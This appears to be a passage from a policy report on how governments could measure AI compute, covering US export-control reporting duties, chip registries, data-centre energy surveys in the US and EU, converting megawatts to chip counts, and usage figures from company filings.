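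BIS published the new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips or servers to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows the site provides, or will provide, more than 12 million total processing performance (TPP) to a restricted company. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

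Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whatever the size of the data centre, because BIS considers those countries likely routes for diversion. A recipient with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States is exempt, provided the exporter reports the shipment. These are the rule's main information duties, as described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026):

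| Duty | Information | When |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly report on exempt shipments to the five countries | The parties and their ultimate parents, destination, other end users, product, TPP, quantity and date | By the first business day of the next month |
| Report on commercial recommender systems | The customer, the TPP it receives and the checks made on it | To qualify for an exemption |
| Records of a foreign data centre's customer checks | Whether restricted persons own or control its customers | Before the shipment, and available to BIS afterwards |
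| Written warning to the recipient | That a later change to a restricted use needs BIS's authorisation | With unlicensed shipments |

The monthly report is the closest of these to a chip count. If an exporter sends 5,000 H100s to an American cloud company's site in Malaysia on 30 November, BIS should know the number, the destination and the parent company by 1 December. Over time, BIS could add up what each American company has shipped to the five countries.

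However, that sum would not measure the stock of chips. If the cloud company moved the same 5,000 chips to Singapore in March, a second report would record them again. The reports need not include serial numbers, so BIS could not be sure from the reports alone that the two batches were the same. The rule also does not require a report when a chip breaks or its owner scraps it.

The records of customer checks could reveal who uses the chips, which a shipment report does not. If a foreign data centre can't or won't provide the information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. This gives the data centre a strong incentive to cooperate, because it risks losing access to chips if it refuses. The duty also continues after delivery, so a site that later starts serving a restricted company above the threshold needs authorisation,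 even if it bought its chips legally from someone else. Sites that were already doing so when the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

The exemption for recommender systems, which rank products or posts for users, is less certain. Katten notes that, according to the rule's introduction, operators serving these systems need a licence after 90 days, which seems to conflict with the exemption in the rule's text.

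Export controls apply to foreign sales. A shipment from an American seller to a data centre in Indiana or Tennessee is not an export, so the largest known AI sites do not appear in the monthly reports. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also generally protects the reported data from public disclosure, and the new rule creates no public statistics.

The Federal Register (2026) sets out a January 2026 cap on certain exports to China. A seller needs a figure for its US sales of the same product to show that it is within the cap. An independent laboratory must also review every shipment before it leaves. BIS could learn a product's US sales from the seller's figure, but not which companies own the chips.

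### How many chips make 12 million TPP

An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the threshold in chips is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers* relays TechCrunch's estimate that about 750 H100s or H200s would reach the threshold. About 330 of Google's faster TPUv7s would also reach it. This is far below the threshold in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for quarterly reports, which a cluster would reach with about 101,000 H100s. But 758 H100s are still useful for training. In a year at 40% utilisation, they would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk.

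The 12 million threshold applies only to the computing power that a site provides to restricted companies. A data centre with 50,000 H100s that rents 500 of them to a Chinese firm is below the threshold, while one with 1,000 that rents out 800 is above it. The need for a licence is therefore a poor indicator of a site's size.

Operators can't avoid the threshold by dividing chips between linked sites. Two sites that each provide 400 H100s to the same restricted company together supply 12.7 million TPP. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the link can be digital, for example when sites share workloads. It is less clear whether suppliers must add together the compute of two unrelated Chinese customers with 500 H100s each. Katten describes the threshold as applying to "a" restricted company and recommends tracking each customer group, while Holland & Knight describes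 compute provided to such "companies" in the plural. Each customer has 7.9 million TPP and the two together have 15.8 million, so the supplier needs a licence only if their compute is combined.

TPP measures speed, and the threshold, as the law firms describe it, has no minimum duration. A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for a day therefore exceeds it, while one that rents 700 for a year does not, despite getting about 255 times as much chip time. A rule meant to measure how much AI computation each company performs would also need to count chip-hours or FLOP.

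### The rule it replaced

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have given BIS a fuller count. It required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for close allies and for small orders. The small-order exception allowed each recipient up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025), or about 1,700 H100s.

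For many countries between the close allies and the embargoed states, the rule also capped the total TPP that companies could import without a special authorisation. To apply the caps, BIS would have needed to keep a running total for each of those countries. A company based in one of them could apply to become a "national validated end user" and build data centres that did not count towards its country's cap. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) calculated that this status could give one company more than six times the TPP otherwise available to its whole country.

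Companies from the United States and certain allies could apply for a "universal" version. In return, they had to report to BIS, keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in those countries, and put no more than 7% in any one other country, such as India.

A company had to count its whole fleet, including chips in the United States, to show that it met the 75% limit. The November 2026 rule has no such limit, and under it exporters file monthly reports on individual shipments. The older rule was better suited to measuring stocks, though it covered only companies that sought the special status, and its reports went to the government. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the older rule, and the November rule formally removed it.

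### Bills to track location and inventory

As introduced in Congress in 2025, the Chip Security Act (S. 1705 and H.R. 3447) would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location, and exporters to inform BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted. It was still a bill in March 2026, when the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2026) opposed it, calling the proposed mechanisms untested and potentially infeasible and warning that they could undermine trust in American chips.

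One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies to a server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow the area further. This might show that a chip registered in Malaysia is really in northern China, but it can't show who owns or rents the chip. As introduced, the bill dealt with exports, so it would not have produced an inventory of American data centres.

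Malaysia is drafting a law that would come closer to a chip inventory. The trade minister wants companies planning data centres to disclose who will operate them, where they will be and how many GPUs (the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) they will bring in, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* adds that the government intends to monitor the sites throughout their lives and ask about their power consumption and large customers. Companies would have to declare only GPUs subject to US export controls, the minister said in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The government expects to introduce the bill in Parliament in 2027.

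The minister said that some companies had rented space in Malaysia, imported GPUs legally and then smuggled them abroad. A count of imports would overstate the stock in such cases. Power figures could reveal a large gap but would not give an exact count, because ten megawatts of rated chip power could mean 14,300 H100s at 700 watts each or 10,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s at 1,000 watts. Tom's Hardware also notes that chips may sit unused long after import, and that reliable checks would need physical inventories or a way to track individual processors.

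### Proposals for a domestic registry

Chaudhry's 2024 comment for the Future of Life Institute sets out a fairly detailed plan for the United States, in which BIS would register large clusters and the individual GPUs in them. The plan keeps the executive order's definition of a large cluster, which sets a threshold of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre.

That threshold works well for finding sites that could train a frontier model, but poorly for measuring chip stocks. A company with 20 separate sites of 50,000 H100s each would own a million chips but have no cluster large enough to register. Chaudhry did not restate the threshold for the reports that data centres would make on their own chips. If BIS required these reports only for registered clusters, they could still miss most or all of a company's chips.

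Chip makers would report large purchases and identify the buyers. American companies with large clusters would report significant chip sales, so that BIS could follow chips to their second owners, including buyers abroad who might be beyond its authority. Chaudhry does not specify how many chips count as a large purchase or a significant sale. A lease would not change a chip's entry, because the chip stays in the same data centre. The data centre would update its figures routinely, and a retired chip would presumably disappear from the next update, but the comment includes no separate report for retirement.

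In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues make a broader case for mandatory reports on who owns compute. They argue that governments need to know where chips are to tell which companies or countries could train powerful models. They describe a registry, preferably international, to which chip producers, sellers and resellers would report transfers. Because such a registry can follow each chip from its first sale, it needs a definition of which chips count but no cluster threshold. Each resale would create a new entry, but leases and retirements don't change a chip's owner, so the registry would need additional reports to cover them.

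If a data centre leaves chips out of a periodic inventory, the next inventory can correct the error, but an unreported sale leaves the wrong owner in a transfer registry until the chip changes hands again or someone inspects it. Chaudhry proposes checking the registry with on-chip mechanisms, starting with a chip's general location and perhaps later covering its history of use. Checking the registry against an annual inventory would be cheaper and would not require new hardware.

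### Cloud providers as reporters

A registry of owners can't show which developer is using the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, so their cloud providers are best placed to report on them. Under a know-your-customer scheme, a provider verifies its large customers' identities and reports them to the government, much as banks report suspicious clients. Chaudhry recommended identity checks and a statement of intended use for domestic customers with "substantial" cloud use, but did not define the term.

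The definition matters because a customer can split its work among providers. If providers had to report any customer that used 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, a developer would go unreported if it rented 12,000 H100s from each of three providers. At 40% utilisation, it would use 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP at each and 1.1 × 10^26 in total. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover all three accounts, and the government could add them up if the providers used the same identifier for the customer. The total would still measure computing power rented rather than the size of a training run, since the customer might be using the chips to answer users.

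When a customer resells its capacity, the provider may know who the reseller is but not who uses the chips. The November 2026 rule partly addresses this problem abroad by covering indirect access and customers that train models for restricted companies. A domestic scheme could require each reseller to identify and report its own large customers. Retired chips wouldn't distort the total, because unused chips add nothing to it.

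Reporting is harder for colocation companies, which provide a building, power and cooling for other companies' machines. Royce Tan, an analyst quoted by The Straits Times, says that they may know little about who ultimately uses the computing capacity, and that most Malaysian operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients. He recommends a secure, confidential reporting channel. Colocation companies could reasonably report whose machines they host, but the owners would have to report who rents the machines.

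### One chip, three reports

Such arrangements already exist and can be hard to untangle. The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026) relays a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data centre owned by YTL. YTL called reports that its data centres had helped transfer chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue", and said it provides space, power, cooling and connectivity within the law. An Alibaba subsidiary also financed Speedmatrix's parent and took Speedmatrix's IT equipment as collateral, so a fourth company had a financial interest in that equipment.

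In a simpler example, firm A owns 10,000 H100s, firm B hosts them and firm C rents them all. If the law asks each firm how many chips it "has", all three can truthfully answer 10,000. The agency would then add up 30,000 chips when only 10,000 exist. It can avoid the error by asking about each role separately:

| | Owns | Hosts for others | Rents from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
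| Firm B | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Firm C | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |

To get the national total, the agency should count each chip once, under its owner on a common date, and add only the first column. The other columns show where the chips are and who uses them, which lets the agency check A's figure. If C sublets 4,000 chips to firm D, C should subtract them and report 6,000, so that the last column still adds up to 10,000.

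The common date prevents another kind of double counting. If A reports its stock in March, sells 2,000 chips in April, and the buyer reports in June, both will include those 2,000. Each owner should also explain the change since its last report:

chips at the start + chips acquired − chips sold − chips retired = chips at the end

If firm A starts the year with 10,000 chips, buys 3,000, sells 2,000 and scraps 500, it must report 10,500 at year's end. The agency can compare the purchases with the sellers' records and ask about any difference.

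The law needs to define ownership. A lender that holds chips only as collateral shouldn't report them, because the borrower still owns them. But a developer might arrange to lease chips for their whole working life from a finance company that holds the legal title. In that case, the law could treat the developer as the owner and require the finance company to name the developer, so that exactly one of them includes the chips in its total.

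## Energy surveys of data centres in the United States and Europe

The United States has no register of the AI chips on its territory, but the federal government plans to start surveying how much electricity data centres use. Larger data centres in the EU have had to report their electricity use since 2024. These surveys cover the buildings where frontier training happens, so they are the closest working model for mandatory compute reporting. However, estimating the number of chips from electricity use requires assumptions about the hardware and what it is used for.

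### What the United States knows now

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the US Department of Energy, already surveys electricity suppliers. Those surveys usually sort customers into residential, commercial, industrial and transportation, according to Grist's *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring*, so they don't list data centres separately. The agency's survey of commercial buildings has had a similar gap. In EIA's *2018 CBECS Data Center Pilot Results* (2021), data centres still belonged to the category "Other".

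Researchers therefore have to estimate. A Harvard-led study in *Nature Sustainability* put the electricity use of 403 hyperscale sites, the very large data centres behind cloud services, at about 82 terawatt-hours (TWh) in the year to April 2025. Tom's Hardware's *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 terawatts of electricity* describes the method. The researchers multiplied each site's maximum capacity by the hours in a year and by an estimate of how hard data centres run. The average capacity was 39.9 megawatts (MW), which makes it possible to work out the third number:

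403 × 39.9 MW × 8,760 hours ≈ 141 TWh at full power

82 ÷ 141 ≈ 58%

ConsumerAffairs' *Large data centers used nearly 2% of U.S. electricity, Harvard-led study estimates* gives a range of 68 to 99 TWh for the sites' electricity use, depending on how heavily they were running, from about 48 to 70% of full power. A meter reading from each site would remove this uncertainty.

Readings would also show how much the study missed. Its 142 sites in Virginia used the equivalent of about 15% of the electricity sold in the state, while Dominion Energy, the state's largest supplier, estimated that data centres bought 28% of the electricity its Virginia subsidiary sold in a year. The two shares aren't directly comparable because Dominion doesn't supply the whole state. But the study included only hyperscale sites that the researchers could verify, and Grist considers the figures likely undercounts.

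Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report: 2025 Update* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) combines data on shipments of computing equipment with models of how much electricity each device and its cooling use. It estimates that data centres could account for 11.8% of US electricity by 2030, with scenarios from 9.5% to 15.3%. Because the estimate is based on equipment shipments, using it to calculate the number of chips would only recover the shipment figures that went into it.

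### The pilots

On 25 March 2026 the EIA launched three voluntary pilot studies. It had identified 196 companies operating data centres in Texas, Washington state, and the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, area (EIA, 2026). It used web questionnaires in Texas and Washington state and interviews in the third area. Each company was to report on at least one data centre in its region, so the pilots could not produce a regional total even if every company replied.

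The questions covered energy sources, electricity consumption, site characteristics, cooling systems and "server metrics". The last topic comes closest to compute, but the announcement doesn't specify what it includes. A count of servers alone would be a poor guide to AI capacity, because one server may hold eight AI chips and another none.

Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley went further, asking the agency to require annual reports from data centres and other large users of electricity (Senator Warren's office, *Warren, Hawley Lead Bipartisan Push For Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements*, 2026). In their letter, published by Senator Warren's office, they argue that the agency already has this power under the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974, which covers facilities engaged in "major energy consumption". If the senators are right, the agency could make an energy survey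 compulsory without a new law and without the Defense Production Act, which the Commerce Department needed for its AI survey.

In its reply, EIA defended the voluntary pilots as the cheapest way to learn which questions would produce good data in a mandatory survey. It expected to finish a second set of pilots by 30 September 2026 and planned to develop one or more mandatory surveys afterwards. The agency had not announced such a plan before, according to *Energy Information Administration announces plans for a mandatory data center survey* (2026), from Senator Warren's office.

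### Form EIA-872

The agency proposed its annual survey, Form EIA-872, on 27 November 2026. It would cover every US data centre with an IT design capacity of at least 1 MW, the power that the building can supply to its computing equipment. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) sets out the main terms of the Federal Register notice:

| Item | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Expected respondents | 1,400, each filing once a year |
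| Total work | 12,200 hours a year |
| Total cost | About $1.16 million a year |
| First survey | 2027, covering the previous year |
| Publication | National statistics, in aggregate only |
| Comments due | 26 January 2027 |

The energy survey takes about 8.7 hours per respondent. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal on frontier models would have taken about 330 hours per company a year if 15 companies had reported. The difference is plausible because an operator can take much of an energy report from meters and electricity bills, while the proposal also covered security and safety tests.

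*美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report by 商傳媒, reports that the survey's definition of a data centre covers a building, or a clearly separate part of one, that houses servers, storage or network equipment, together with its cooling and backup power. The definition also covers campuses whose buildings share power and cooling, which makes it harder to avoid the survey by dividing a large site into small buildings. Two linked sites in different towns would presumably still need separate filings, even if a developer used both for one training run.

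According to the notice, the survey covers energy consumption and "energy-related physical and operational characteristics", but the notice doesn't list the questions. The quoted phrase could include the number of servers or accelerators (the specialised chips that do most AI computation) and the share of electricity used for AI work, or it could mean little more than floor area and cooling equipment. Researchers can use the comment period to ask for a count of accelerators by chip model.

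The notice also does not state whether filing would be mandatory. The agency's reply to the senators suggests that it will be. A voluntary survey would be much weaker, because the operators of the largest sites could decline.

The EIA would collect the answers under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018. This law makes wilful disclosure a crime and limits the use of answers to statistical purposes unless the respondent consents. The protection also applies within the government. If an operator reported a new 400 MW site, the EIA could include it in a national total but could not pass the report to the Bureau of Industry and Security to help it look for unreported training clusters.

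That restriction may make operators more willing to answer fully, since their answers can't lead to an investigation. It also means a statistical survey can't be used to supervise frontier developers. A government that wanted both statistics and supervision would need a second report, or a law allowing one report to serve both purposes.

Annual reporting is slow for this industry. The first survey would cover 2026, and the agency has not set a date for the results. Epoch AI estimates that AI computing capacity is growing 2.6-fold a year. If that rate continued and the results appeared at the end of 2027, capacity would be 2.6 times what it was when the survey period ended. Grid planners, historians of the industry and anyone testing an estimate could use such a series, but it would be much less useful for finding out who is currently ahead.

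### Reports from electricity suppliers

Electric utilities will be a second federal source of data. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act became law on 3 December 2026, the date of The White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026). *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) cites a senator's fact sheet saying that utilities would have to report their sales to data centres separately. The EIA must add computing sites to Form 861, its existing survey of utilities, according to 商傳媒.

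Unlike the new survey, this change wouldn't depend on data centres' cooperation, because utilities already file Form 861 and measure sales for billing. The EIA could also compare the two sources. If operators in a region reported using 10 TWh and utilities reported selling them 14 TWh, the EIA would know that some sites were missing or that the two groups had defined data centres differently.

However, sales figures leave out electricity that a site generates itself. A data centre with its own gas plant might use 200 MW but buy only 50 MW from the grid, so its supplier's sales figures would include only a quarter of the site's demand. The survey of operators should therefore cover on-site generation as well as purchases.

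The two sources may also differ in what they reveal about individual sites. The EIA publishes much of its Form 861 data by utility. If it did the same for data-centre sales, and a small utility served only one large site, the published figure would amount to that site's consumption. The agency might withhold such figures, which is a problem for all statistics on a few large companies.

Grid authorities are also collecting information on large sites. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate transmission, has approved a proposal for utilities to report customers using 50 MW or more to a register of large loads, including in PJM, the largest US grid region, according to 商傳媒. The purpose is to keep the grid reliable, which depends on how much power a site may suddenly draw or stop drawing. Whether the chips are training a model or answering users matters only if it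 affects those changes in demand.

### A bill for public reports on large sites

H.R. 9183, a bill in the House of Representatives, would cover far fewer data centres than Form EIA-872 because it has a threshold of 50 MW. But it provides for public posting, which would let readers look up a particular large site instead of seeing only a national total.

The 50 MW threshold would exclude more than half of the 403 hyperscale data centres in the Harvard-led study, which had a median capacity of 36 MW. That would be a serious gap in a count of national electricity use, but it matters less for frontier AI because the leading sites are far larger. Epoch AI estimates the New Carlisle site in Indiana at about 1.1 gigawatts, 22 times the threshold.

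A threshold in megawatts also covers less computing as chips improve. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts (kW) of site power. A 50 MW site, which the bill would cover, could therefore run about 36,000 H100s, slightly more than the 32,500 needed to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation. A site with B200s could do the same 90-day run on about 29 MW, which the bill would not cover, because a B200 is roughly 2.3 times as fast as an H100 and uses only about 1.4 times the power.

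### The Texas survey

The grid operator in Texas, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), sent more than 250 questions to more than 400 projects and asked companies whether it could publish their answers. About 95% responded, but by 3 December 2026 only six had agreed to publication under their names.

Only six out of 400, or 1.5%, agreed to publication. The length of the questionnaire evidently didn't stop companies from answering, and agreeing to publication would then have taken almost no further work. The effort of preparing figures therefore can't explain why so few agreed. Companies were willing to give the grid operator information that they were unwilling, or at least not yet willing, to make public.

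Some companies may have withheld consent because they were still negotiating for land or a grid connection and did not want rivals and landowners to know their plans. Others may have expected local opposition, or may not have answered the request, which had the same effect as refusing. Because some projects may never go ahead, a company might object to publishing a forecast for 2029 but accept publication of an operating data centre's electricity use last year.

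Even with these reservations, consent is a weak basis for a public register. The six projects can't represent the other 400 or so, and a company with an unusually large site has more to lose from agreeing. If legislators want named figures for most large sites, they will probably have to require publication, though they could delay it or limit it to a few quantities.

### The European database

The EU has gone furthest in making energy reports from data centres routine. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive and a supplementary 2024 regulation require data centres with an installed IT power demand of at least 500 kW to report every year. The first reports were due in September 2024, and later ones are due each May. Sites used only for defence or civil protection are exempt.

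Operators report floor area, installed IT power, total electricity use, water use, renewable energy and reused waste heat. They also report data traffic and the capacity of their servers and storage. Server capacity is based on a performance test designed for general-purpose servers, not AI accelerators, so a site with 50,000 AI chips could report it correctly and still give little idea of how much AI training the site could do.

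The reports don't link a site's electricity use to any model. The AI Act's documentation form includes the energy used to train each model, but a provider may have trained it at several sites, in or outside the EU, that also did other work. Officials could compare a model's training energy with the sites' electricity use only if they knew where and when the training took place.

The public part of the database contains totals and averages, for the EU and its member states, of measures such as installed IT power, electricity and water use, and efficiency. The Commission and national authorities see the individual reports but have to keep them confidential.

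This has led to a dispute because the directive seems to call for more disclosure. Under the directive, member states must require operators to publish the listed information, except where the law protects trade secrets or confidentiality. The 2024 regulation extends that exception to all the information on individual data centres in the database by treating it as commercially confidential.

Operators can argue that competitors would learn about a site's customers and spare capacity from combined data on its power, traffic and equipment. This argument is more convincing for data traffic than for total electricity or water use, which reveal less about the business and which neighbours have an interest in knowing. A regulation could require some items to be published and keep others confidential. Keeping everything confidential is easier to administer, because officials don't have to judge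 each claim, but it withholds figures that may not need protection.

Many EU data centres that should have reported in the first round did not, so the published totals cover only part of the industry. Correcting for the missing sites requires some idea of their size. Suppose that half of a country's 100 data centres report a total of 600 MW. If the other 50 are similar, the true total is 1,200 MW. If they are small sites averaging 2 MW, it is 700 MW, but if one of those small sites is replaced by a new 500 MW AI campus, it is almost 1,200 MW. A compliance rate based on the number of sites is therefore a poor guide to the share of electricity or computing power in the database.

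A rising response rate can also make capacity appear to grow faster than it did. If reported capacity rises from 600 to 900 MW in a year, some of the increase may come from old sites that reported for the first time. To measure real growth, the Commission could compare only the sites that reported in both years, then add new sites by the date they opened.

On 21 September 2026 the Commission proposed rating labels for data centres. A label can give the public some information about a named site without disclosing its full report. Labels are less useful for measuring compute, because ratings usually describe efficiency, not size. Efficiency is often measured as power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a site's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. A 2 MW site and a 300 MW site can both have a PUE of 1.2. A label would also have to show installed IT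 power to help people track AI capacity.

### From megawatts to chips

Suppose a site has 200,000 AI chips and draws 300 MW when they are all running:

300,000 kW ÷ 200,000 chips = 1.5 kW per chip

This covers each chip's share of the processors, memory and network equipment around it, and of the cooling. If another site with the same hardware draws 100 MW, it should have about:

100,000 kW ÷ 1.5 kW ≈ 67,000 chips

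The estimated chip count depends first on which power figure the survey collects. The 1.5 kW per chip is a share of the whole site's power, while Form EIA-872 and the EU database define their thresholds by IT power. If the site has a PUE of 1.2, its computing equipment uses 250 of the 300 MW, or 1.25 kW per chip. At that rate, a site with 100 MW of IT capacity could hold 80,000 chips. Using 1.5 kW instead would undercount them by about 13,000.

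Annual electricity use can also mislead by understating the number of chips at a site. A 100 MW site that runs at 58% of full power on average, the rate implied by the Harvard-led study, uses about 508,000 megawatt-hours a year. That average of 58 MW would suggest only 39,000 chips. The other 28,000 might have been idle for part of the time or arrived in September. A survey that asked for peak demand and year-end capacity as well as annual consumption would help distinguish these cases.

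The chip generation matters even more. By Epoch AI's rule, a B200 needs about 2 kW of site power, so fewer fit within the same 100 MW, but they provide more compute. The table shows how the estimate changes when AI chips get all or half of the site's power.

| What runs at a 100 MW site | Number of AI chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Only H100s | 71,000 | 71,000 |
| Only B200s | 50,000 | 114,000 |
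| H100s on half the power | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| B200s on half the power | 25,000 | 57,000 |

An outsider who knew only that the site drew 100 MW could estimate its number of chips only to within almost a threefold range, and its H100-equivalents to within a slightly wider one. Knowing when the site opened would narrow both ranges, since a data centre completed in 2026 is unlikely to be full of H100s. But owners also replace the chips in older buildings, so a site's computing power may double while its electricity use stays the same.

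The share of power that goes to AI is harder to estimate, because data centres also store files, stream video and run companies' ordinary software. At 1.5 kW per AI chip, the full 16,080 MW of the 403 sites in the Harvard-led study would supply 10.7 million chips, but this figure is meaningless without knowing how much of the power went to AI. ConsumerAffairs notes that the available data did not establish that share.

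The usual types of data centre don't show whether a site is used for frontier AI either. They include internal, colocation and hyperscale sites, according to the notes to ARI's *Information is Power* (2026), a paper that argues for more transparency about data centres. These types describe who runs a building and for whom, so a hyperscale site might be used to train a frontier model or to run an online shop.

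Hourly readings could give a few clues about what a data centre is running. Electricity demand from serving users tends to rise and fall over the day, while a long training run continues through the night. But an operator can fill the quiet hours with training or other work that can wait, which makes its total demand look steady. Even perfect readings would not distinguish a run that produces a leading model from thousands of smaller experiments.

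Asking how many accelerators of each model a site contains, and how much of its IT power goes to them, would remove most of the uncertainty. If a colocation company can't answer both questions, the survey could get the power figure from the company and the chip count from the machines' owner.

Collecting both chip counts and power demand would also let an agency check one against the other. If an owner declares 30,000 H100s at a site where its equipment draws 100 MW, the chips would account for 42 MW at 1.4 kW each. The remaining 58 MW might be used for ordinary cloud computing, which the owner could show from its equipment records, or it might be powering another 29,000 undeclared B200s.

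## Usage and spending figures in existing company filings

Two existing laws make companies publish usage or spending figures under their own names. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines to publish how many people use them, and US securities law requires companies with publicly traded shares to publish their accounts. Neither law directly requires companies to report compute or chip stocks. User counts reveal very little about either, but company accounts reveal more. Since autumn 2026, the published accounts have included those of Anthropic, the first independent frontier developer to publish a prospectus.

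### ChatGPT's monthly users

Article 24(2) of the DSA requires companies to publish user numbers every six months, as the news site DIGIT explains. Each figure is a monthly average for the EU and includes anyone who actively views or interacts with the service, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT search grows rapidly in Europe*. Someone who uses a service once a month counts as much as someone who uses it all day.

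OpenAI reports the average number of users of ChatGPT search, which looks things up on the web. The average was 41.3 million in the six months to March 2025 and 120.4 million in the six months to September 2025. OpenAI's latest notice, *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, gives about 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026.

These figures exclude people who chat with ChatGPT without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, call an earlier count of 159.1 million "only a slice" of ChatGPT's EU users. They also note that OpenAI has since built search fully into the product. Some of the growth may therefore come from ChatGPT searching more often, not from more people using it. OpenAI warns readers not to rely on the number for anything except DSA compliance.

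A service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU can face stricter duties. ChatGPT search was far above that by September 2025, but it was unclear whether a chatbot that writes answers instead of listing links is legally a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* argued in February 2026 that it is, because legal classification should depend on what the service does. On 31 August, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. It called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that responds to prompts partly by searching the web, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*.

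The designation has not widened the published count, which still covers only search. It does bring other duties from January 2027, including risk assessments, independent audits and data access for approved researchers. These researchers could ask for more detailed usage figures, but only to study systemic risks such as illegal content or effects on elections, so they would find it hard to justify a request for ChatGPT's total computation.

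User counts also suit some developers better than others. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses that pay by the token, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, and one such customer may run a model for millions of people or for none. The user test in H.R. 8094 partly addresses this by including people who reach a model through another company's product.

### A short chat and a long agent task

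Even a complete user count would be a poor guide to compute, because people use models so differently. A dense model with 100 billion parameters performs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so a short chat with a 100-token question and a 400-token answer takes about 10^14 operations.

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, often using other software. Suppose a task starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files and takes 50 calls to the model. The model writes 500 tokens in each call, and another program returns 500 more after every call but the last. Each call depends on all the earlier text, but providers can avoid most of the repeated processing by storing its results, which is called caching.

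| | Short chat | Agent task |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the model | 1 | 50 |
| Tokens written by the model | 400 | 25,000 |
| Tokens read or written, each counted once | 500 | 59,500 |
| Tokens read or written, counted again at every call | 500 | 1,750,000 |
| Compute with caching, FLOP | 1.0 × 10^14 | 1.2 × 10^16 |

The agent task takes about 120 times as much compute as the chat. Without caching, it would take 3,500 times as much. If a million people each have one short chat a day, the model performs 3 × 10^21 FLOP in a 30-day month. If they each set one agent task a day instead, it performs 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, although the user count is still one million.

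Published measurements suggest that such a gap is realistic. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), an August white paper on measuring companies' emissions, puts the electricity use of a median Gemini text prompt at 0.24 watt-hours. It cites a benchmark in which reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps, use about 30 times as much energy as ordinary ones. A single agent request can trigger from five to more than 50 model calls. Electricity use per task varies more than a hundredfold across the types of work in the white paper.

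### Why token totals are hard to compare

Token counts track computation more closely than user counts do, but a token total is meaningful only if the company says which tokens it counts. The agent task above could add 25,000 tokens to a company's total if the company counts only output, 59,500 if it counts each token once, or 1.75 million if it counts cached input every time. Two companies could report totals that differ by a factor of 70 for identical work. A company could also sharply increase its total by switching definitions.

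Developers also divide text into tokens differently, so the same page may be 600 tokens for one model and 800 for another. Images and sound need their own conversion rules. Some systems run smaller models alongside the main one to check requests for safety or decide which model should answer, and a company may or may not count the smaller models' tokens.

Internal use is harder to account for. Anthropic's own models wrote 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. A token total for outside customers would leave out that work, while a combined total would make Anthropic's products look more widely used than they are. The quarterly summaries that California and New York require cover the risks of internal use but not its amount. A reporting rule could require companies to report internal and external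 tokens separately.

A token total for each model would still be hard to convert to compute without knowing the model's size. Processing one trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10^22 FLOP on a dense model with 10 billion parameters and 8 × 10^23 on one with 400 billion. Regulators could avoid this problem by asking for the total computation used to run all models in a month.

### The fields proposed for emissions reports

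The August white paper proposes a standard disclosure table to help companies that buy AI services estimate the resulting emissions. For each frontier model, the provider would report electricity use per token, local grid emissions, data-centre overhead, and the emissions from making the hardware and training the model. The white paper advises customers to ask first for electricity use per token and the region where the model runs.

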